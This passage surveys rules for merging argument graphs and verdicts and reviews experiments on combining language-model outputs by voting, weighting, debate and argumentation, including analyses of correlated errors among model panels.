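These agents have to merge their graphs. Other agents share a graph but reach different verdicts on it, so they have to merge the verdicts.

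### Merging attack graphs

Chen and Endriss (2019), in *Preservation of Semantic Properties in Collective Argumentation*, asked which features shared by all the agents' graphs survive merging. Their results mostly concern independent rules, which decide on each attack based only on which agents report it. The main exceptions to the negative results involve the nomination rule, a quota rule with a threshold of one, which accepts an attack if any agent reports it.

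| Feature that all the agents' graphs share | Independent rules that preserve it |
|---|---|
| A given set of arguments has no internal attacks | all that never add an attack nobody reported |
| A given set has no internal attacks and defends all its members | the nomination rule, alone among quota rules |
| A given set is a stable extension | the nomination rule, among others |
| The grounded extension is not empty | only rules that let some agent veto attacks |
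| There are no cycles | only rules that let some agent veto attacks |
| A given argument is acceptable | only dictatorships |
| A given set is the grounded extension | only dictatorships |

The veto results assume at least as many arguments as agents and a rule that treats all attacks alike. The dictatorship results and the uniqueness of the nomination rule assume at least four arguments and a rule that accepts every attack all agents report and only attacks that at least one agent reports. The result on acceptability holds for six standard criteria, including the grounded and stable ones.

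Majority voting on attacks between arguments can make a group reject an argument that every member accepts. Suppose two of three agents think that argument D attacks argument A. One of them also thinks that B attacks D, and the other thinks that C does. The third agent sees no attacks. All three accept A, the first two because another argument defends it and the third because nothing attacks it. But the first two agents disagree about which argument attacks D, so each attack on D fails 2 to 1. The attack on A passes 2 to 1, and the group rejects A.

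The nomination rule would keep both counterattacks and accept A, but it fails in other cases. In the earlier cycle example, agents 1 and 3 both accept C. In a group of just those two, the rule accepts all three attacks they report and recreates the cycle, so C is no longer acceptable. This refutes a remark in *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Chen and Endriss, 2017) that the nomination rule preserves acceptability with up to three arguments. The 2019 version instead states that strict majority voting preserves acceptability for three arguments under the grounded criterion. The errata to the 2017 version correct some definitions and fill a gap in one proof, but withdraw no theorem.

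The dictatorship theorems hold because acceptability links attacks to one another. In the example with D, a group that accepts D's attack on A must accept at least one of the two counterattacks to keep A acceptable. In other graphs, a group that accepts two attacks must accept a third. Endriss and Umberto Grandi had already shown that an independent rule that respects both kinds of link and meets a few basic conditions must copy one agent. Their proof adapts Arrow's method for voting.

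The quota formula for propositions also works for cycles, with k as the number of attacks in the longest possible cycle. The quota must exceed (k − 1)/k of the number of agents. With seven agents and four arguments, a quota of six prevents cycles. With seven arguments, the quota has to be seven, so any single agent can veto an attack.

Aggregation rules that give up independence avoid these theorems. Sylvie Coste-Marquis and colleagues proposed one such approach, distance-based merging, in 2007. A designer can require a distance-based rule to return only graphs with a chosen feature, but computing the outcome is intractable in general, as it is for the Kemeny rule.

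### Merging verdicts on a shared graph

Iyad Rahwan and Fernando Tohmé (2010) studied agents who agree on which arguments attack which but evaluate the arguments differently. Each agent labels every argument accepted, rejected or undecided. An agent is coherent if it accepts an argument exactly when it rejects all its attackers, and rejects an argument exactly when it accepts at least one attacker. Combining the agents' labels by giving each argument its most common one can produce an incoherent result.

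For example, suppose arguments A and B both attack C. A and D attack each other, and so do B and E, so an agent can reasonably accept or reject either A or B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | accept | reject | reject |
| Agent 2 | reject | accept | reject |
| Agent 3 | reject | reject | accept |
| Most common label | reject | reject | reject |

The group rejects C even though it has rejected both of C's attackers. Later impossibility theorems showed that any rule meeting certain similar conditions has the same problem.

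Caminada and Pigozzi (2011), in *On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation*, gave up independence to guarantee a coherent result. Their sceptical operator labels an argument accepted or rejected only if all the agents do, and marks every other argument undecided. It then withdraws any acceptance or rejection that the remaining labels do not justify. The credulous operator starts by keeping an acceptance or rejection if at least one agent holds it and none holds the opposite, then withdraws unjustified labels in the same way. A third, super-credulous operator also adds whatever follows from the labels that remain. None of the three accepts an argument that an agent rejects, or rejects one that an agent accepts.

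The drawback is that the operators can leave arguments undecided, as all three do with A, B and C in the table. If only agents 1 and 2 take part, both reject C, but for different reasons. The operators mark A and B undecided, which leaves C without an accepted attacker, so they mark C undecided too, even though both agents rejected it.

A group that wants a definite result could instead break the cycles. In *Breaking the Cycle*, Müller, Istenič Urh and colleagues, including Endriss (2024), assumed that each agent ranks the arguments that lie on cycles. A voting rule merges the rankings, and the group then deletes every attack within a cycle by a lower-ranked argument on a higher-ranked one. This leaves a graph with no cycles and therefore unambiguous verdicts. Müller and colleagues required only that the group accept an argument if every agent would accept it using its own ranking, and reject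 an argument if every agent would reject it that way.

Nearly all standard voting rules fail this test once at least four arguments lie on cycles. Suppose three agents have different favourites among P, Q and R, but all rank S second. S beats each of the others by two votes to one, so many voting rules put it first. Suppose also that S and each of the other three attack each other, that P, Q and R all attack T, and that T attacks U. Each agent's favourite survives S's attack and defeats T, so all three agents accept U. Under the group's ranking, S defeats P, Q and R. This leaves T with no surviving attacker, so the group accepts T and rejects U, which every agent accepts.

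Rules that adopt one agent's entire ranking always pass, because the chosen ranking has every property that all the rankings share. The rule can pick the most common ranking or the one closest to the rest, so it need not be a dictatorship. The same method would work for attack graphs. A group that copies the graph closest to the others preserves every feature in Chen and Endriss's list, and finding that graph only requires comparing the agents' graphs in pairs. But the group ignores any good arguments that only the other agents found.

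### Systems that merge arguments from language models

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines arguments from several language models in four steps to decide whether a claim is true. Unlike in Dung's graphs, arguments can support as well as attack each other, and each has a strength between 0 and 1.

1. Each model writes up to three arguments for or against the claim. In the two-layer version, it then writes up to three for or against each of those. The result is a tree with the claim at its root.
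2. A program joins the trees at the claim. It either keeps every argument or merges arguments from different trees that a text-similarity model finds close in meaning.
3. Another language model scores each argument on its own merits. The claim gets either a neutral 0.5 or a score of its own.
4. A formula called DF-QuAD updates the scores from the outermost arguments inwards. The system judges the claim true if its final score is at least 0.5.

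DF-QuAD combines two supporters with strengths s and t into a total support of 1 − (1 − s)(1 − t), and combines attackers in the same way. If the two totals differ by d, the claim's score moves a fraction d of the way to 1 when support is greater, or to 0 when attack is greater. For example, supporters with strengths 0.6 and 0.5 give a total support of 0.8. With one attacker of strength 0.5, the difference is 0.3, so a claim that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.65.

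Ng and colleagues used three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini) to write the arguments and a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, to score them. They tested the system on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. One baseline built and evaluated a separate tree for each model in the same way, then took a majority vote of the three verdicts.

| Method (accuracy in percent) | Common misconceptions | Multi-step reasoning | Medicine |
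|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three small models | 72.4 | 64.2 | 57.0 |
| Vote of separate trees, neutral claim, one layer | 68.3 | 66.1 | 56.8 |
| MArgE, neutral claim, one layer | 71.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| Vote of separate trees, scored claim, two layers | 81.1 | 78.5 | 66.9 |
| MArgE, scored claim, two layers | 83.7 | 80.4 | 73.3 |

Merging the trees beat voting on their verdicts in every comparison shown, by 1.2 to 6.4 points. Letting GPT-4o mini score the claim added far more, 13.3 points on average. With that scoring, MArgE beat GPT-4o mini alone by 3.5 points on misconceptions and 1.0 on reasoning, but scored 2.7 lower on medicine. With 500 claims per set, a one-point lead could easily be due to chance. Merging similar arguments lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average.

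MArgE also did well against debates in which two of the small models argued opposite sides and GPT-4o mini judged. Its one-layer version beat every arrangement of the debaters in six of nine comparisons. The debates' accuracy depended heavily on which model took which role. With Llama and Phi, it ranged from 59.4% to 84.2% on misconceptions.

Gorur, Rago and Toni took a related approach to forecasting in *Retrieval and Argumentation Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, presented at the AAMAS conference in 2026. Their system adds retrieved information to arguments from several language-model agents.

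Han, Xiong and Ma (November 2026) reported a broader test in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*. They compared several argumentation methods with simpler ones, using the newer model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They included ArgLLM, the single-model predecessor of MArgE, but not MArgE itself. They also tested two methods of their own. Qnt-Arg has a model write arguments from the viewpoint of each speaker in a debate, then applies DF-QuAD. Qlt-Arg treats retrieved passages as arguments, and when two passages conflict, the more credible one attacks the other. A language model answers after seeing the passages, their credibility scores and which of them are in the grounded extension.

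| Task | Best argumentation method (%) | Best other method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Did a reply change the poster's mind? | 72.3 | 70.3 |
| Who won an online debate? | 77.7 | 77.7 |
| Who won a debate in Chinese? | 67.9 | 66.5 |
| Who gained more audience support? | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Who won a US Supreme Court case? | 81.0 | 83.6 |
| What happened to a Wikipedia article proposed for deletion? | 97.8 | 97.8 |
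| Fact-checking with conflicting sources (CONFACT) | 80.3 | 78.6 |
| Fact-checking real-world claims (AVeriTeC) | 80.5 | 80.0 |
| Checking research reports (DeepFact-Bench) | 87.5 | 86.5 |

No method was best on every task. Qnt-Arg had the top argumentation score on all six debate tasks and Qlt-Arg on the three fact-checking tasks, but neither did well on the other's tasks. ArgLLM scored 65.7% at best across the debate tasks, compared with 74.4% for asking DeepSeek directly. The best scores in the table also come from different settings, which inflates both columns.

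As with MArgE, much of Qnt-Arg's accuracy came from a model's direct estimate. Qnt-Arg scored 78.4% overall on the debate tasks when the claim started from the estimate of a decision model, which is built to return probabilities instead of text. It scored 74.7% with a neutral start, below the decision model's own 77.0%. When the decision model was at least 80% confident, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

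There is better evidence for the formula itself. Han and colleagues gave a language model the same graph, scores and starting estimate and asked it to judge. The model reached 75.1%, more than three points below DF-QuAD. The grounded extension was less useful. In 73% to 94% of the fact-checking cases, depending on the dataset, it contained every passage and so could not help choose between them. On CONFACT, telling the model which passages were in the extension raised accuracy only when combined with the credibility scores.

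### Whether these merging steps preserve agreement

Chen and Endriss's theorems do not apply directly to MArgE. They assume that agents consider the same arguments and disagree about the attacks between them, whereas MArgE's models contribute different arguments and a single scorer rates them all. Still, keeping every argument resembles the nomination rule, so the same questions apply. Joining trees at their root produces another tree, which has no cycles. Merging similar arguments, however, can create a cycle if the program compares arguments from different layers. If one model uses P to support Q and another uses Q to support P, merging the two copies of each argument produces a cycle.

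When the claim starts at 0.5 and the program keeps every argument, the merged tree keeps any verdict on which all the separate trees agree. Under these conditions, a tree's verdict is "true" exactly when the product of (1 − strength) over the claim's supporters is no larger than the same product over its attackers. Merging the trees multiplies the supporter products together and the attacker products together, so an inequality that holds in every separate tree also holds in the merged one.

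This guarantee no longer holds when the scorer rates the claim, which is the more accurate setting. Suppose the scorer gives the claim a starting score of 0.25, and two models each produce one supporter of strength 0.9 and one attacker of strength 0.5. Each tree raises the claim to 0.55, so the system judges it true. In the merged tree, total support is 0.99 and total attack is 0.75, so the claim reaches only 0.43 and the system judges it false. The second supporter adds much less than the second attacker because support was already close to its maximum of 1.

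Merging similar arguments can overturn a unanimous verdict even when the claim starts out neutral. Suppose two models give the same supporting argument, of strength 0.6, and different objections, each of strength 0.5. The claim comes out true in both trees. After merging, the support is still 0.6 but the objections combine to 0.75, so the claim comes out false. That may well be the right answer, since the models found one reason for the claim and two against it. Voting on the separate trees always preserves unanimity, but it was less accurate than MArgE in the tests, so preserving unanimity is not a good proxy for accuracy.

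Qlt-Arg's attacks always run from more credible passages to less credible ones, so its graphs have no cycles. But the language model that gives the final answer can depart from the grounded extension, so the formal guarantee does not cover that answer. The credibility scores come from a single model. If several models ranked the passages and a standard voting rule merged their rankings, the system could reject a passage that it would accept under every model's own ranking, a problem that Müller and colleagues identified.

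## What experiments with groups of language models show

### The jury theorem and connected questions

Designers who combine the outputs of several AI agents mostly want the right answer. The classic argument that voting achieves this is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each voter has the same probability, above one half, of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the voters err independently. The majority's accuracy then rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 87% of the time in a group of seven and 97% of the time in a group of 21.

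Dietrich and List extend the theorem to many connected questions. Their version uses the median rule, which is majority voting when the answers are yes or no. It assumes that agents err independently, that their judgments follow the same probability distribution, and that they are competent on every question. An agent is competent if it has a better than even chance of not overestimating the true value and a better than even chance of not underestimating it. Under these conditions, the group's answer to every question becomes almost certainly correct as the group grows. Contradictions then disappear without any special rule, because the true answers are consistent.

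Competence on every question is a strong assumption when one answer depends on others. Suppose p and q are both true, and each agent judges each of them correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors. An agent that deduces its view of "p and q" from these judgments accepts it only 36% of the time. A large group that votes by majority on each proposition will therefore almost certainly accept p, accept q and reject "p and q", and this contradiction becomes more likely as the group grows. In such a group, the premise-based rule will almost certainly give the right answer on "p and q", while the conclusion-based rule will almost certainly give the wrong one.

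| Agents | What is true | Premise-based rule is right on "p and q" | Conclusion-based rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | p and q | 50% | 22% |
| 7 | only p | 79% | 94% |
| 101 | p and q | 96% | under 1% |
| 101 | only p | 98% | over 99% |

The conclusion-based rule leans towards "no", which helps a small group when "no" is correct. The premise-based rule is much safer in a large group.

Majority contradictions are fairly common when agents have no competence. If three agents each pick one of the four consistent judgment sets on p, q and "p and q" at random, their majority outcome is inconsistent 9% of the time. This figure approaches 25% as the group grows.

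Dietrich and List call the assumptions of their theorem "very unrealistic", since agents share evidence and can all be misled by it. They prove a weaker result in which agents only tend to be competent, and err independently once all common influences are taken into account. Larger groups are still more accurate, but usually only up to a limit. Suppose each agent is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of questions and 30% of the time on the rest, where the evidence misleads everyone. One agent is right 62% of the time, and even a huge group cannot do better than 80%.

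### How many independent votes a panel contains

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far language models are from judging independently. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI it picks the better of two hypotheses, and in RewardBench the better of two chatbot replies.

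Kohli recorded which items each model got wrong and calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of models. With k models and an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). This is the number of independent voters whose average error rate would vary as much as the panel's. It equals k when errors are uncorrelated and 1 when all the models make the same errors. On MNLI, the average correlation among the nine models was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the effective number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

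| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote of nine models (%) | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single model (%) | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Predicted majority vote with independent errors (%) | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

The prediction comes from a simulation in which each model keeps its own pattern of errors but votes independently of the others on items of similar difficulty. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, compared with fewer than one expected in the simulation. When all nine agreed on an answer, they were wrong 9% of the time.

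Choosing models from different companies helped little. The models in each of the three most strongly correlated pairs came from different families, and a panel with only the best model from each family had 1.93 effective votes on MNLI. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the nine-model panel's effective votes from 2.18 to 1.94.

In the first three datasets, the "correct" answer is the majority label of 100 people, and many items are ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable interpretations. But RewardBench has fixed answers, and the panel had even fewer effective votes there.

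Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in newer models. On RewardBench, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56. Together they had 1.4 effective votes, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had about 3.5 effective votes.

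More effective votes do not guarantee a better answer, because their number measures how much independent evidence a panel provides, not how good each vote is. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small ones and got 3.8 effective votes, but the majority's accuracy was 91.5%, below that of the three frontier models.

Correlated errors threaten accuracy more than consistency. If more than half of the agents hold the same judgment set, the majority outcome is that set, so it is consistent. A panel of similar models may therefore rarely need a rule that repairs contradictions, but its consistent answers can still be wrong.

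### Voting, weighting and discussion

In multi-agent debate, several models read one another's answers and revise their own, usually before a final vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested how much the discussion adds. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, on topics such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The copies either voted immediately or first debated for two to five rounds.

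| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Best form of debate | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

For Qwen, the whole advantage of voting comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the best debate 84%. On the other six benchmarks, debate scored 73.4% and voting 73.2%. For Llama, voting still leads by 2.3 points when arithmetic is excluded.

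Choi and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. In their model, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and picks each answer with probability proportional to its tally. After each round, it adds the answers it has just seen to its tallies. Suppose five agents each start with a tally of six for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five answers will be right, so each agent's tallies will become nine and six, and its expected probability of being right is still 0.6. This makes the probability a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value.

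The theorem assumes that agents count answers and ignore the quality of the arguments. If good arguments persuade agents more often than bad ones, debate can raise accuracy. In the experiments, however, the agents' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, as the model predicts.

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of ending a discussion between three personas of one Llama 3 model. In four, the personas discussed the question for three rounds and then voted. In the other three, they stopped as soon as enough of them agreed. With the 8B version, voting scored 13.2 points higher on reasoning tasks, and consensus scored 2.8 points higher on knowledge tasks.

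Most of the gap between voting and consensus on reasoning tasks comes from one dataset of murder mysteries, where voting scored 54.8% and consensus 28.4%. On that dataset, the small model often failed to follow the prompt under the consensus protocols, and the larger 70B version did not show the same gap. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, the two approaches differed by 0.2 points.

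More elaborate ballots did not help either. Across all six tasks, the agents averaged 47.6% with one vote each, 46.1% when ranking the answers, and 47.7% when dividing 25 points among them. Approval voting, which lets an agent vote for as many answers as it likes, produced no decision 59% of the time because the agents tended to approve everything. Accuracy on the multi-step questions rose by about 3 points when each agent drafted an answer before seeing the others' answers.

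Consensus protocols also depend on whether agents' stated agreement reflects their positions. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had newer models discuss 50 opinion questions. Under friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet in 92% to 97% of comparisons, the models chose the same option at the end as at the start. A protocol that stops when agents report agreement may therefore be responding mainly to the tone of its prompts. However, these questions have no correct answers, so the models had less reason to change their minds than on a factual task.

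Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) got better results from discussion in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*. They used one small model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models answered separately, then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree. The tasks were to estimate the number of discs in a jar, assess research papers, look for harmful behaviour in records of an AI agent's work, and forecast World Cup results.

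In all four tasks, the agreed answer was more accurate than the average of the three initial answers. In the jar task, discussion helped more than just showing the models one another's estimates. But groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion in the two tasks where the researchers tested such groups.

This last result largely reconciles the study with *Debate or Vote*, whose agents were mostly copies of one model. *Debate or Vote* also compared discussion with a majority vote, which ignores a lone outlier, whereas Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues compared it with an average, which one bad estimate can distort. In their study, discussion may have worked partly by informally giving the better model more weight.

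The best single model beat the discussing group on three of the four tasks. Google's model was best at the jar and football tasks and Anthropic's at assessing papers, so a designer could not have known in advance which model would do best. Discussion among different models is a reasonable choice when the best model is unknown. If the designer has enough questions with known answers to identify the best model for a task, using that model alone may be better.

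An alternative is to weight the votes. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Majority Voting* that if models err independently, the best weight for a model with accuracy x on questions with K options is the natural logarithm of (K − 1)x / (1 − x). For yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the stronger model outvotes five weaker ones. When the correct answers are unknown, the method estimates each model's accuracy from how often the models agree.

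| Accuracy (%) | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better chatbot reply | 72.2 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 89.3 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| Predicting who will leave a maternal health programme | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

These figures are for four fairly strong models. Across 16 combinations of stronger and weaker models, the gain over majority voting reached 14.2 points. By contrast, weighting models by their accuracy added at most 0.2 points in Kohli's panel of nine models. Their accuracies were similar, from 64% to 72% on MNLI, so the weights were nearly equal and seldom changed the result. Weighting is therefore most useful when a panel mixes strong and weak models, and it cannot correct an error that nearly all of them share.

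### Choosing a winner when debaters want to win

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies two debaters who care only about winning, unlike the agents in the experiments above, which are all supposed to look for the right answer. The judge announces the rule for choosing the winner in advance, the debaters present evidence, and the judge can check that the evidence is genuine. The results are mathematical, and the paper does not test the rules on language models.

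In their main example, a politician asks two economists whether past increases in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. One side has 32 supporting cases and the other has 8, but the politician has time to check only four from each. Both can supply four, so counting the cases presented doesn't show which side has more. The politician can put all possible sets of four cases in a random order and choose the economist who presents the higher-ranked set. The better-supported side can form 35,960 sets and the other only 70, so the wrong side wins about 0.2% of the time. If each side presented one case under the same kind of rule, the wrong side would win 20% of the time.

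This rule works even if neither debater knows what evidence the other has. If they do know, a different random rule can make the error fall even faster as the better side's advantage in evidence grows. Computing a given rule's error rate takes polynomial time, but deciding whether any error-free rule exists is NP-complete.

These low error rates depend on the correct side having many more valid arguments. That may be true of historical cases, but many true facts can also support a false claim. The rule would then favour the side with more material, even if the other side had one decisive objection.

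### A system that combines reasons

The voting and discussion experiments above score each question separately, so they don't show how a group should combine its reasons into a verdict. In *Are You the A-hole?*, Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026) built a system that combines the reasons in human comments into a verdict. The comments come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly.

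GPT-5.1 reads each comment and extracts yes-or-no judgments on four premises: whether the poster caused unjustified harm, intended it, showed empathy and apologised. It also rates the quality of the comment's reasoning. These ratings determine two weights between 2 and 50, one for the comment's judgments on harm and intent and another for those on empathy and apology. A MaxSAT solver then finds the set of answers that conflicts with the least total weight of judgments, and a decision tree turns those answers into a verdict.

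| Harm | Intent | Empathy or apology | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | either | either | the poster is not at fault |
| yes | yes | either | the poster is at fault |
| yes | no | yes | nobody is at fault |
| yes | no | no | everyone is at fault |

In Munir and colleagues' algorithm, every condition given to the solver concerns a single premise, so the solver can minimise the total by choosing the side with more weight on each premise separately. The whole system is therefore a premise-based rule with weighted majority votes, which a program could compute by adding up the weights. Munir and colleagues present the solver as the component that makes the result consistent, but any combination of the four answers is possible, so there are no contradictions for it to resolve.

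It can therefore reach a verdict that most of the commenters would reject. Suppose three comments have equal weight. The first commenter thinks the poster caused harm intentionally, the second thinks the poster caused harm by accident and then apologized, and the third thinks the poster had bad intent but caused no harm. Under the system's decision tree, only the first commenter's view implies that the poster is at fault. But two of the three see harm and two see bad intent, so the system finds the poster at fault, just as premise-based voting leads to a finding of liability in the contract case.

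The solver also does not always protect a good argument from a crowd, although Munir and colleagues suggest that it does. In their example, an expert with a weight of 50 is supposed to win against ten careless commenters with a weight of 5 each, but the two sides tie at 50.

In a test on 600 contentious posts, the system's verdict differed from the forum's 62% of the time. The forum's verdict is the label on the highest-scoring comment, so it is one person's view that many readers endorsed, although Munir and colleagues describe it as a majority label. The 62% therefore doesn't measure how often premise-based and conclusion-based voting disagree. The data already contain most of what that comparison needs, because commenters usually state a verdict as well as their reasons. Counting those verdicts with the same weights would give a conclusion-based result for each post.

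Munir and colleagues also report 86% agreement between the system and independent human evaluators. This suggests its verdicts are plausible, but it does not show how much the aggregation rule contributes compared with the weights and the decision tree. Having one model read every comment also creates a new source of correlated error. If GPT-5.1 tends to classify as intentional what a commenter described as careless, it will repeat that mistake across many comments, and adding more comments will not remove it.
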